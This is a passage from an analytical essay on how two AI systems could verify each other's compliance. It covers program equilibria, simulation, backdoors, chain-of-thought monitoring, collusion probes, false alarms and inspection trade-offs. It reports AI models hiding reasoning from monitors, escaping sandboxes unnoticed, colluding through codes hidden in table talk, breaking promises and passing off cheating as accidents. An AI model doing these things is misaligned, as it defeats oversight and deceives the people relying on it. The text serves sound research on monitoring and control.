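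Defensive methods can leave both systems worse off. Minimax gave the row player the best result it could expect from a strong opponent, but A and B aren't in a zero-sum game. If each refuses to lend the other computing power for fear of a trick, both lose the benefit of sharing. They could still rely on reports when lending, where their interests mostly agree, and keep inspections random. Customers can't judge whether A has understood B, but with a public draw and an independent auditor they could check that A inspected the logs it was supposed to.

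## Reading the other system's code and reasoning

A has trouble judging how deeply B reasons because it sees only what B does. Human rivals can't solve this problem, but B is a program. If B's firm handed over the program, A could read it, prove things about it, or run a copy to find out what B would do.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose nobody inspects anything for one night, and each system chooses whether to keep to its limit. The table uses the points that *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about the difficulty of cooperating. A's points come first.

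| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by cheating than by complying, and the same is true for B. So both cheat and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both complied.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, moved the choice back a step. Each firm writes a program to choose on its behalf, and a shared computer lets each program read the other's text before it acts. Both firms can then submit this program:

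> If the other program's text is identical to mine, comply. Otherwise, cheat.

Two copies of the program have the same text, so both comply and each firm gets 3 points. If one firm submits any other program, the texts differ, so the other firm's program cheats and the firm that deviated gets at most 1 point. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning neither firm would gain by submitting a different program. The firms play only once, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on reputation or the threat of later revenge.

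Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, and so are some unfair bargains. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, a firm can always secure 1 point. If B always complies and A cheats half the time, A averages 3.5 points and B averages 1.5, so this unfair bargain can be stable.

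The test for identical text is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that differs from the original only by a comment. The original would still cheat against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A and B come from different firms and probably share little code, so they would always fail the test.

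### Cooperating with a different program

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a proof. Their program, FairBot, complies if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will comply with it, and cheats otherwise. If its rules of proof lead only to true statements, FairBot never complies with a program that cheats it.

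It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. One might expect both to find no proof and cheat. In fact they both comply, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument has four steps:

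1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs comply.
2. Each program would find it, learn that the other complies, and so comply.
3. Anyone can confirm step 2 by reading the two programs, so the formal system can prove "if there is a proof that both comply, then both comply".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both comply. Each program finds this proof and complies.

The argument doesn't require the two programs' source code to match, so it works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different formal systems. It favours compliance over cheating because the programs act on proofs of compliance and don't search for proofs of cheating.

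FairBot also complies with a program that complies with everyone, even though it could get 4 points by cheating. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would cheat against a program that always cheats before it will comply. PrudentBot complies with itself and with FairBot but cheats against programs that comply with everyone. If A worked like PrudentBot and B were honest whatever A did, A would exceed its limit, which would be bad for the people who depend on that limit.

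Real programs can't search for proofs for ever, but versions that search up to a large enough length still cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found some designs that cooperate when one might expect them to cheat, and others that cheat when one might expect them to cooperate, even though each side can see the other's true operating procedures in full.

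In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) determined the outcome of one pairing, which had been an open problem, and checked their proofs with the proof checker Lean. They also studied programs that have only partial information about each other, such as the other's model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because if the dilemma is whether to report the other system's misconduct, cooperating means keeping quiet.

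### Running the other program

Instead of using proofs, A could run a copy of B and see what the copy does. But if B decides by running a copy of A, then A's copy of B runs a copy of A, which runs another copy of B, and so on, so neither system ever reaches a decision.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple solution that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. The program complies without simulating the other program 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one complies without simulating, which takes 100 programs on average. Each program in the chain copies the next, so both systems comply. A firm that submits a program that always cheats gets 4 points 1 per cent of the time and 1 point otherwise. Its average is 1.03 points, compared with the 3 it would get if its program complied.

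According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), this program is easy to build and works against programs that are hard to interpret. But with three players, the number of simulations keeps growing, because each one has to simulate two others 99 per cent of the time, so it starts 1.98 new ones on average. By the tenth round, more than 900 new simulations would start in each round.

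### When simulation costs something

Simulating a large AI system takes computing power, so A might prefer to trust B without checking. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this problem in a game where only one side can simulate the other.

Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble takes $150,000, which includes all of Alice's savings. Without simulation, Alice expects theft and declines, so neither gains anything.

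Bobble now shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to simulate it for $7,000 and learn exactly what it will do. If she could count on it being honest, she would save the money and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then gain by telling it to steal. So both sides randomise:

- An honest AI earns Bobble $25,000. A dishonest one earns $150,000 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. These are equal on average when she trusts it blindly one time in six.
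- Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever the AI would have stolen it. She is indifferent when the chance of theft is 7 per cent.

Alice therefore simulates five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked away. The table shows the same calculation for other costs.

| Cost of simulating | Chance of theft | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
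|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2% | 83% | $22,500 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| More than $20,000 | Alice walks away | 0% | $0 | $0 |

As in the inspection game, lowering the cost of simulation reduces theft but doesn't make Alice simulate more often, because how often she simulates depends only on Bobble's payoffs. The chance of theft approaches zero as the cost does. If somebody paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it, and Bobble would always be honest.

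Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that this holds for a whole class of games. If the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated, and simulation is cheap enough, the game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without simulation. But the old equilibrium can remain. If simulating costs $7,000, Alice still walks away without doing it when she thinks the chance of theft is 72 per cent or more.

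A commitment would help here too. If Alice could commit to simulating slightly more than five times in six, Bobble would always be honest, and she would gain about $19,200, nearly $3,000 more than she would without the commitment.

Simulation doesn't help both sides in every game. In a zero-sum game, it can benefit only the simulator. In other games, it can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on one of them keeping a secret. A and B are partly in conflict, so B's firm might reasonably refuse to let A simulate B.

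### Whether the code shown is the code running

In Tennenholtz's game, the computer runs the same files that the programs read, but A and B run on their own firms' machines. As Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn, B's firm could share fake code, or share the real code and change it later. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the file would reveal any later change to it, but wouldn't show that B was running that file. Someone both firms trust would have to run B or check the machines that do.

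Simulation also fails if B can tell that it is in one. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars detected tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. To fool B, A's simulation would need realistic jobs, messages and records, some of which might be available only to B's firm.

A may learn little even from the right code. FairBot is a few lines long and deliberately easy to reason about, but a modern AI system consists mostly of billions of numbers produced by training. A could read all of them without learning what B will do, and the results on FairBot don't show how to prove anything about such a system. Simulation avoids this problem because A can run B without understanding it. But each run shows only what B does in one situation, so A may miss a plan that B would carry out only in a situation A hasn't thought of.

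### Planted behaviour that nobody can feasibly find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that reading a whole system won't reveal some kinds of hidden behaviour. In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's answer. Anyone with the secret key can get an application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. On ordinary applications, the model is as accurate as one without a backdoor.

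Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first applies to any model of this kind. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, it can't feasibly find even one where the model's answer differs from an honest version's. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, which is easy to check but infeasible to forge without the key. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This backdoor isn't designed to withstand inspection of the model's code, because a reader might notice the part that checks signatures.

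The second result is stronger but covers fewer models. Even if the bank has the complete model and all the training data, no efficient method can tell whether the model has a backdoor. The company follows the prescribed training procedure exactly and tampers only with its starting random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. For one kind, the proof depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for codes meant to resist quantum computers. For the other kind, the proof depends on the assumption that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to detect.

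Neither proof shows that systems like A and B contain undetectable behaviour. Developers usually adjust all of a network's layers in training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive that. Both proofs also concern backdoors that somebody plants deliberately, so they don't cover a plan that B forms by itself. Adding random noise to each input can disable even an undetectable backdoor, provided the noise is larger than the change that triggers it. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much to expect can plan for it.

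Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrowed the threat further for attackers who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data. Their backdoor works only if the model learns the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender with the full model and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and kept its rule from the defender. The defender still has to obtain examples of triggers, which may be difficult.

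This protects B against an outsider who corrupts its training data more than it protects A against B's firm, which controls the whole training process. The two firms could rule out the second of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors by generating the starting random numbers together and having B's firm prove cryptographically that it used them and followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof would take much more work than the training. The firms would also have to agree on a standard procedure, and B's firm may regard its own as a trade secret.

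### Reading written reasoning

A could also look for plans in B's written reasoning, without having to decipher B's internal numbers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers use this method alongside others, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Evidence from 2026 supports the warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, and that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected.

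One reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes without written working, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. If planning an overrun is no harder than these problems, B might not need to write the plan down.

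Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

A third test shows how much a monitor can miss if it has access only to a system's actions. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

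Written reasoning can also become less revealing if developers penalise what it contains. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 model, which learned to hide the signs of deceptive reasoning after being penalised for it, and kept misbehaving.

If A catches B by reading B's reasoning, and B's firm then trains B to avoid penalties, B may learn to write less incriminating reasoning instead of complying. The firms could agree to use reasoning only to decide which logs to examine, and to impose penalties only for overruns that the logs confirm. That would weaken but not remove the pressure on B to hide its reasoning, because incriminating reasoning would still make B more likely to be caught.

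### Reading internal states

B can't edit its internal activity as easily as its written reasoning. Researchers read this activity with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns associated with a particular kind of behaviour.

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes probes for detecting collusion, or secret cooperation, between agents. In one test, an agent counted cards at blackjack and used a code hidden in ordinary table talk to tell a teammate when to bet more. Although the researchers had trained the probes on a very different task, the best method for each of four model families scored an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance level. Claude Sonnet 5, which was told to look for suspicious behaviour and saw only the conversation, flagged every game, including the honest ones. The probes were less reliable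 in other scenarios.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a flaw in how researchers had tested such probes. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction and refused. The Oxford group's published probe couldn't distinguish these agents from the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. Another detector flagged 85 per cent of the refusers and 88 per cent of the colluders.

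They then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from what the agents could see. So this probe too had mostly been detecting the agents' instructions, not their decisions. If A's firm used a probe like this on B, the firm might accuse B of a plot that B had turned down.

Mohsin and Rahman did find signs of the decision to collude itself. They gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices. With the instruction removed, the probe scored 0.73. They also trained some models to have a collusive goal without being instructed, and probes identified these models with an AUROC of 0.995. The second result is encouraging for finding goals that come from training, but the probes may have detected some other trace of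 that training.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe trained on free choices caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude. If a probe could detect B's overruns equally well, A would have to use it on about 45 per cent of nights to deter B, given the payoffs from the inspection game. Such a probe would be useful, but its error rates might not hold for B. Mohsin and Rahman found that merely rewording the prompts made a probe's false-alarm rate unreliable. They also cite an experiment in which a probe caught fewer colluders after the researchers warned them about it, and B would know about any probe that the agreement allowed.

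A would also need access to B's internal activity, which B's firm has but may not want to share. If B's firm ran the probe itself and reported the results, A would have to trust them. An independent auditor could run probes on both systems and give each firm only the results. The auditor could also measure the probes' error rates in advance by staging overruns, as long as it included cases in which a system was ordered to overrun and refused.

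## How false alarms lead to retaliation

Logs, meters and probes sometimes indicate a breach that never happened. If system A punishes system B for one of these false alarms, B loses points despite complying, and it may retaliate. A false alarm can therefore lead two systems to punish each other even though both intend to keep their agreement.

### What an alarm means when cheating is rare

The rarer cheating is, the smaller the share of alarms that are real, as the inspection game showed. Suppose B exceeds its limit on 1 per cent of nights. A examines every log, catches 90 per cent of the overruns and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the nights when B complies. Over 10,000 nights, A catches 90 overruns and wrongly accuses B 495 times, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real. Treating an alarm as near-proof because the test is "90 per cent accurate" ignores the base rate, which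 is how common cheating is.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps, but errors still add up over time. If the rate is 1 per cent a night and B never cheats, A has a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 nights. B is also watching A, and the chance that at least one of them wrongly accuses the other in that time is 87 per cent. If the first alarm ended the agreement, it would last about 50 nights on average, even if neither system cheated.

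States have come close to acting on such errors. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how the US Department of Defense found intruders in its networks in 1998, while the country was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

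### Punishing by rule

A and B could agree in advance on a limited punishment. In the game below, both see the same alarm. On a normal night both comply, and each earns v points. A system that cheats gains an extra g points that night. The alarm sounds with probability d if one of them cheats and f if both comply. After an alarm, they stop cooperating for T nights and earn nothing, then resume cooperating. A point tomorrow is worth D points today, where the discount factor D is a little below 1.

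Let V be the value to each system of being in a normal night, counting everything that follows. Each earns v tonight. If no alarm sounds, tomorrow is another normal night, worth D·V today. If one does, normal nights return T nights later than they would have, so the future is worth only D^T times as much. A punishment therefore destroys a share K = 1 − D^T of the future value, and solving for V gives:

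V = v / (1 − D + D·f·K)

Cheating raises the chance of a punishment from f to d, so both comply as long as:

g ≤ D·(d − f)·K·V

In this example, v = 1, g = 2, D = 0.95 and T = 5. Two monitors each raise false alarms 1 per cent of the time, so f is about 0.02. If d is 0.8, the right-hand side is 3.1, which is more than 2, so neither system gains by cheating. The table also shows results for worse alarms. Its last three columns give the shortest punishment that would deter cheating, the value of the agreement with that punishment, and the share of nights lost to punishment.

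| d | f | Right-hand side, T = 5 | Shortest T that works | V | Nights lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 3 | 19.0 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 8 | 17.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 15 | 6.6 | 75% |

With a five-night punishment, cooperation fails in the second and third rows. A longer punishment restores it in both. If the alarm misses more cheating, the punishment must be longer, but the systems still rarely have to carry it out. They need an even longer one if the alarm sounds falsely one night in five, and they then spend most of their time carrying it out. With no false alarms, V would be 20. If d stays at 0.8 and f rises above about 0.23, no punishment works, not even a permanent one.

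### Price wars that nobody started

This game is a simple version of the model in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), which was devised to explain how cartels behave. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so when the price drops, it can't tell whether a rival overproduced or customers simply bought less. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the firms go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then resume the cartel. If they earn nothing from competition, the model's formula for the cartel's value is the one for V above.

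In equilibrium, no firm cheats, so when the price falls below the trigger, every firm knows that weak demand is the cause. The price war starts anyway. No firm gains by staying out of it, because a firm that restricts output while the others compete loses money. The firms would be better off if they all ignored the low price, but if they were known to do that, overproducing would no longer bring a penalty, and they would start to overproduce.

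By the same logic, A and B must carry out the punishment after an alarm even though, if the agreement works, nearly every alarm is false. They can safely excuse an alarm only on evidence that a cheating system could not have produced, such as a meter reading from the electricity supplier. Such evidence in effect lowers f.

Outsiders can easily misread these episodes. With figures close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Green and Porter argued that such price wars could be what held a cartel together, whereas economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was collapsing. A regulator who saw A and B stop cooperating for a week could not tell from this whether anyone had cheated or whether the agreement was in trouble.

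Learning programs can develop this behaviour on their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put simple trial-and-error learners into a market based on Green and Porter's. The programs were not told to collude and could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices up by threatening price wars, which began harshly and then faded. A fall in demand set off these wars just as real undercutting did.

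### When only one side sees the alarm

Cartel members all see the same price, so they know when a price war has begun and when it will end. A and B may have no such common signal, a situation economists call private monitoring. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes its difficulty to the players' lack of shared information.

Suppose A misreads B's log on Monday as showing a violation and punishes B on Tuesday by exceeding its own limit. B complied on Monday and has no information about A's false alarm, so it interprets A's overrun as cheating and punishes A on Wednesday. A had treated its Tuesday punishment as the end of the dispute, so it interprets B's response as an unprovoked breach and retaliates on Thursday.

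The next table shows long-run averages for two systems that cheat only in retaliation. Each exceeds its limit whenever the other appeared to do so the night before, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Detection probability | Each system retaliates | Both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% of nights | 91% of nights |
| 0.9 | 9% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Better detection makes the cycle of retaliation worse, because the cycle ends only when one system fails to notice the other's retaliation. With perfect detection, that never happens. The first false alarm leaves the two systems taking turns punishing each other, and eventually another leads both to retaliate every night.

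*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports a similar decline between copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small language model from Google. The copies played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the game reversed 10 per cent of their moves at random. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The agents' moves then fell out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

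False alarms may lead to retaliation even when both systems get nearly identical readings. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, consider a seemingly lenient rule under which each system ignores its first alarm and stops cooperating permanently after its second. Suppose A's and B's alarms almost always sound together, but one night in a thousand B hears one that A doesn't. After 2,000 nights without an alarm, A hears its first. Under the rule, A should keep cooperating, but B is twice as likely to have already had one stray alarm as to have had none. If B has had one, tonight's alarm is its second, and it is about to stop cooperating. A therefore does better to stop immediately, and B can reason the same way.

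Mailath and Morris showed that this rule fails unless the two sets of readings agree perfectly. Under fairly general conditions, only rules that depend on a fixed number of recent signals reliably withstand small differences between the readings. If alarms lapse after ten nights, the chance that B has a current false alarm that A doesn't know about is only about 1 per cent, however long the agreement has run.

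### What patience and talk can recover

Game theorists' benchmark for how much cooperation private monitoring allows is the folk theorem. Under this theorem, players who interact repeatedly and care about the future almost as much as the present can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proved that the theorem holds for two players with private monitoring in almost all games, even without communication, provided each player can receive enough different signals.

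A small example shows how cooperation without talk can work. Keep the same payoffs, and suppose that a system loses 3 points on any night when the other exceeds its limit. Instead of retaliating after every alarm, each does so with probability r, chosen so that one overrun gains exactly as much as it loses:

2 = 0.95 × 3 × r × (d − f)

With d = 0.99 and f = 0.01, r is 0.72. Each system then retaliates on 2.4 per cent of nights, down from 50 per cent in the table. Neither system gains by cheating or by letting an alarm pass, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. Economists call it belief-free because neither system has to guess what the other has seen.

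However, a belief-free equilibrium requires each system to be exactly indifferent between cooperating and cheating. If A retaliated slightly less often, B would gain by cheating every night. If A retaliated slightly more often, B would do best never to retaliate, which would leave A free to cheat. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) proves that essentially none of these equilibria can withstand small changes in how opponents behave. Real systems with imperfectly known payoffs would probably not stay in one for long.

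Communication can make cooperation more robust. Sugaya showed in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012) that patient players who can talk can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the one-shot equilibrium, if each player's actions affect the signals in statistically distinguishable ways. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023), every player makes a public announcement after receiving a private signal each round. Players are then strictly worse off if they deviate, whereas results without communication usually rely on players being indifferent between deviating and not. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies an earlier theorem of this kind to firms that promise to share security information and privately judge whether the others are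 doing so.

The theorems are about what becomes possible as patience approaches its limit, so they don't settle whether a discount factor of 0.95 is enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a bound that applies at any level of patience:

gain from cheating ≤ √[ D/(1 − D) × detectability × variance of payoffs ]

All the quantities are averages over the course of the game. For an alarm that either sounds or doesn't, detectability is (d − f)² / [f(1 − f)], where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. It equals 31 when d is 0.8 and f is 0.02. It falls to 7.4 if d drops to 0.4, and to 2.3 if f rises to 0.2 instead, so the increase in false alarms does more harm on this measure too. The bound holds whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects them all. Sharing information can prevent misunderstandings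 between A and B, but it can't make up for evidence that is too weak.

### Cheating that looks like an accident

A dishonest system can also use any excuse that protects an honest one. Baliga and colleagues recount that while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, the Iranians spent more than a year blaming the failures on faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.

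Suppose A decides to overlook up to three alarms in every hundred nights. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an honest B exceeds this allowance in fewer than 2 per cent of hundred-night periods. A dishonest B that knows when the alarm has sounded can use up the rest of the allowance by cheating. Near the end of the period it will typically have had one false alarm, so it can cheat until the alarm has sounded twice more. If A catches 80 per cent of overruns, B can overrun two or three times in each period without exceeding the allowance, and its record stays within what A expects from bad luck.

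Messages make it easier for an agent to pass off a deliberate defection as a random reversal. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some of their agents to deceive for their own benefit. These agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, while agents with no such instruction broke about 1 per cent. The researchers counted it as a lie when an agent blamed a random reversal for a deliberate defection. The wording of the deceivers' private reasoning didn't show which promises were false. Their internal activity separated false promises from sincere ones perfectly, though the comparison included only 25 sincere ones.

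In the two-player game, lying benefited the liar only briefly, because the victim could stop cooperating, and both ended up worse off. Lying benefited the deceiver much more in a game where four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain. A lone deceiver among three well-meaning agents earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them, because the others couldn't withhold the resource's benefit from only the deceiver. A and B are closer to the two-player case while they are the only users of the pool. If other systems join, withdrawing cooperation from B may hurt all of them.

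More users would also make it easier for B to hide its actions among those of others. Baliga and colleagues model a defender who faces several possible attackers and can't be sure which one struck. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. American officials say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of its earlier attacks.

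Private alarms also give the watcher an excuse. If A exceeds its limit and says it was punishing B for something it saw in the logs, B cannot check whether that is true.

### Forgiving, sharing records and waiting

Forgiveness is the easiest way to end a feud, and it works best where the evidence is weakest. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should not simply threaten more retaliation after every signal. It may do better to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and more against attackers whose attacks are easy to attribute. They also find that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, while detecting more attacks of uncertain origin can weaken it. However, B could learn which evidence A treats as ambiguous and cheat only through overruns that leave no other kind. If A lets old alarms lapse, it also can't punish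 small breaches that add up slowly. Mailath and Morris cite work showing that in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, limiting memory drastically reduces the cooperation that symmetric strategies can sustain.

If A has to record an alarm in a shared register before it retaliates, B knows that A's overrun on Tuesday is a punishment and when it will end. Exchanging messages raised the chance that Tirapongprasert and colleagues' neutral agents would return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, from 9 to 22 per cent.

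Several cartels of the 1990s replaced price wars with compensation. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, sent their sales figures to one member, who compiled a monthly scorecard. Any firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy from firms that had sold less than theirs. The makers of citric acid had a similar system, in which independent Swiss auditors checked the figures.

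Compensation suits A and B because it moves points from one to the other without destroying them. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, a transfer of 2.7 points on the night after an alarm is enough to deter cheating. If false alarms are equally common for both systems, the mistaken transfers cancel out over time and the agreement keeps its full value of 20. But the alarm has to show which system cheated. And because A gains whenever it accuses B, someone other than A has to confirm the overrun.

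The records also have to be accurate. One lysine producer, Ajinomoto, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and another admitted to giving the others misleading figures, but the cartel still largely succeeded. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that truthful reporting can be an equilibrium under such a scheme if demand isn't too volatile, which for A and B would probably mean a fairly predictable workload.

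A delayed response gives A time to check. In the example at the start, an alarm meant cheating 15 per cent of the time. If a second, independent examination with the same error rates also reports a breach, the probability of cheating rises to 77 per cent. Requiring two independent alarms before punishment also helps in the third case in the punishment table, where d was 0.8 and f was 0.2. It lowers d to 0.64, but it lowers f to 0.04. With a five-night punishment, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 1.4 to 2.2, and both systems comply.

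This works only if the two examinations are independent, because reading the same faulty meter twice adds no information. The second check also has to be quick, because a delayed punishment deters less. A two-night delay would lower the right-hand side to about 1.9, and cooperation would fail again even if nobody cheated during the delay. B might well cheat during that time, since it would know that a punishment could be coming anyway, or strike first if its own monitoring had shown it where A was weak.

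## Why being open to inspection can be dangerous

A can learn how to hurt B from the same records it uses to check whether B is complying. If B opens its logs, A learns which processors B depends on and when B is busiest. An honest B may therefore have good reason to keep A out, and A can't easily tell an honest B from one that is hiding an overrun.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

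In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this problem is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, so rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to do less of it. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting in enough inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman use a model to explain why it might refuse.

The model has two states. A monitors, and B might arm. Each round has four steps:

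1. A either acts against B, for instance by going to war or building up its own arms, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. Acting against B ends the game.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment may fail, but if it succeeds, B can demand a larger share from then on.
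4. A may detect the investment before the next round, and is more likely to if B is open. There are no false alarms.

Opening up can also improve A's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors may learn where to strike.

In a deal, B doesn't arm and A offers it a better share in return. The deal has to meet two requirements. A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B won't try it, and what A learns must not be so useful that A would rather attack than keep the deal. If A can meet the first requirement with its own spies and satellites, B can stay closed. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if:

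least openness that deters B from cheating ≤ greatest openness that is safe for B

Coe and Vaynman proved that if openness gave A no advantage in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating. B could then safely allow monitoring good enough to deter it from cheating.

Some invented numbers show how this might apply to the two AI systems. In the inspection game, B complied if it had at least a 20 per cent chance of getting caught on any night. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 points to A, but A could end it by using what it has learned to sabotage B. If sabotage gains A 60 points multiplied by the detection probability, A will keep the agreement only if that probability is 33 per cent or less. Both systems will then keep to the agreement at any level from 20 to 33 per cent. If the same logs revealed twice as much about B's weaknesses, A's limit would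 fall to about 17 per cent, and no level would work because B needs at least 20 per cent to comply.

### Iraq and the inspectors

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had proved this and the United States had left it alone. But Iraq had successfully hidden much of its earlier work, so only very intrusive inspections could have shown whether it had any weapons of mass destruction.

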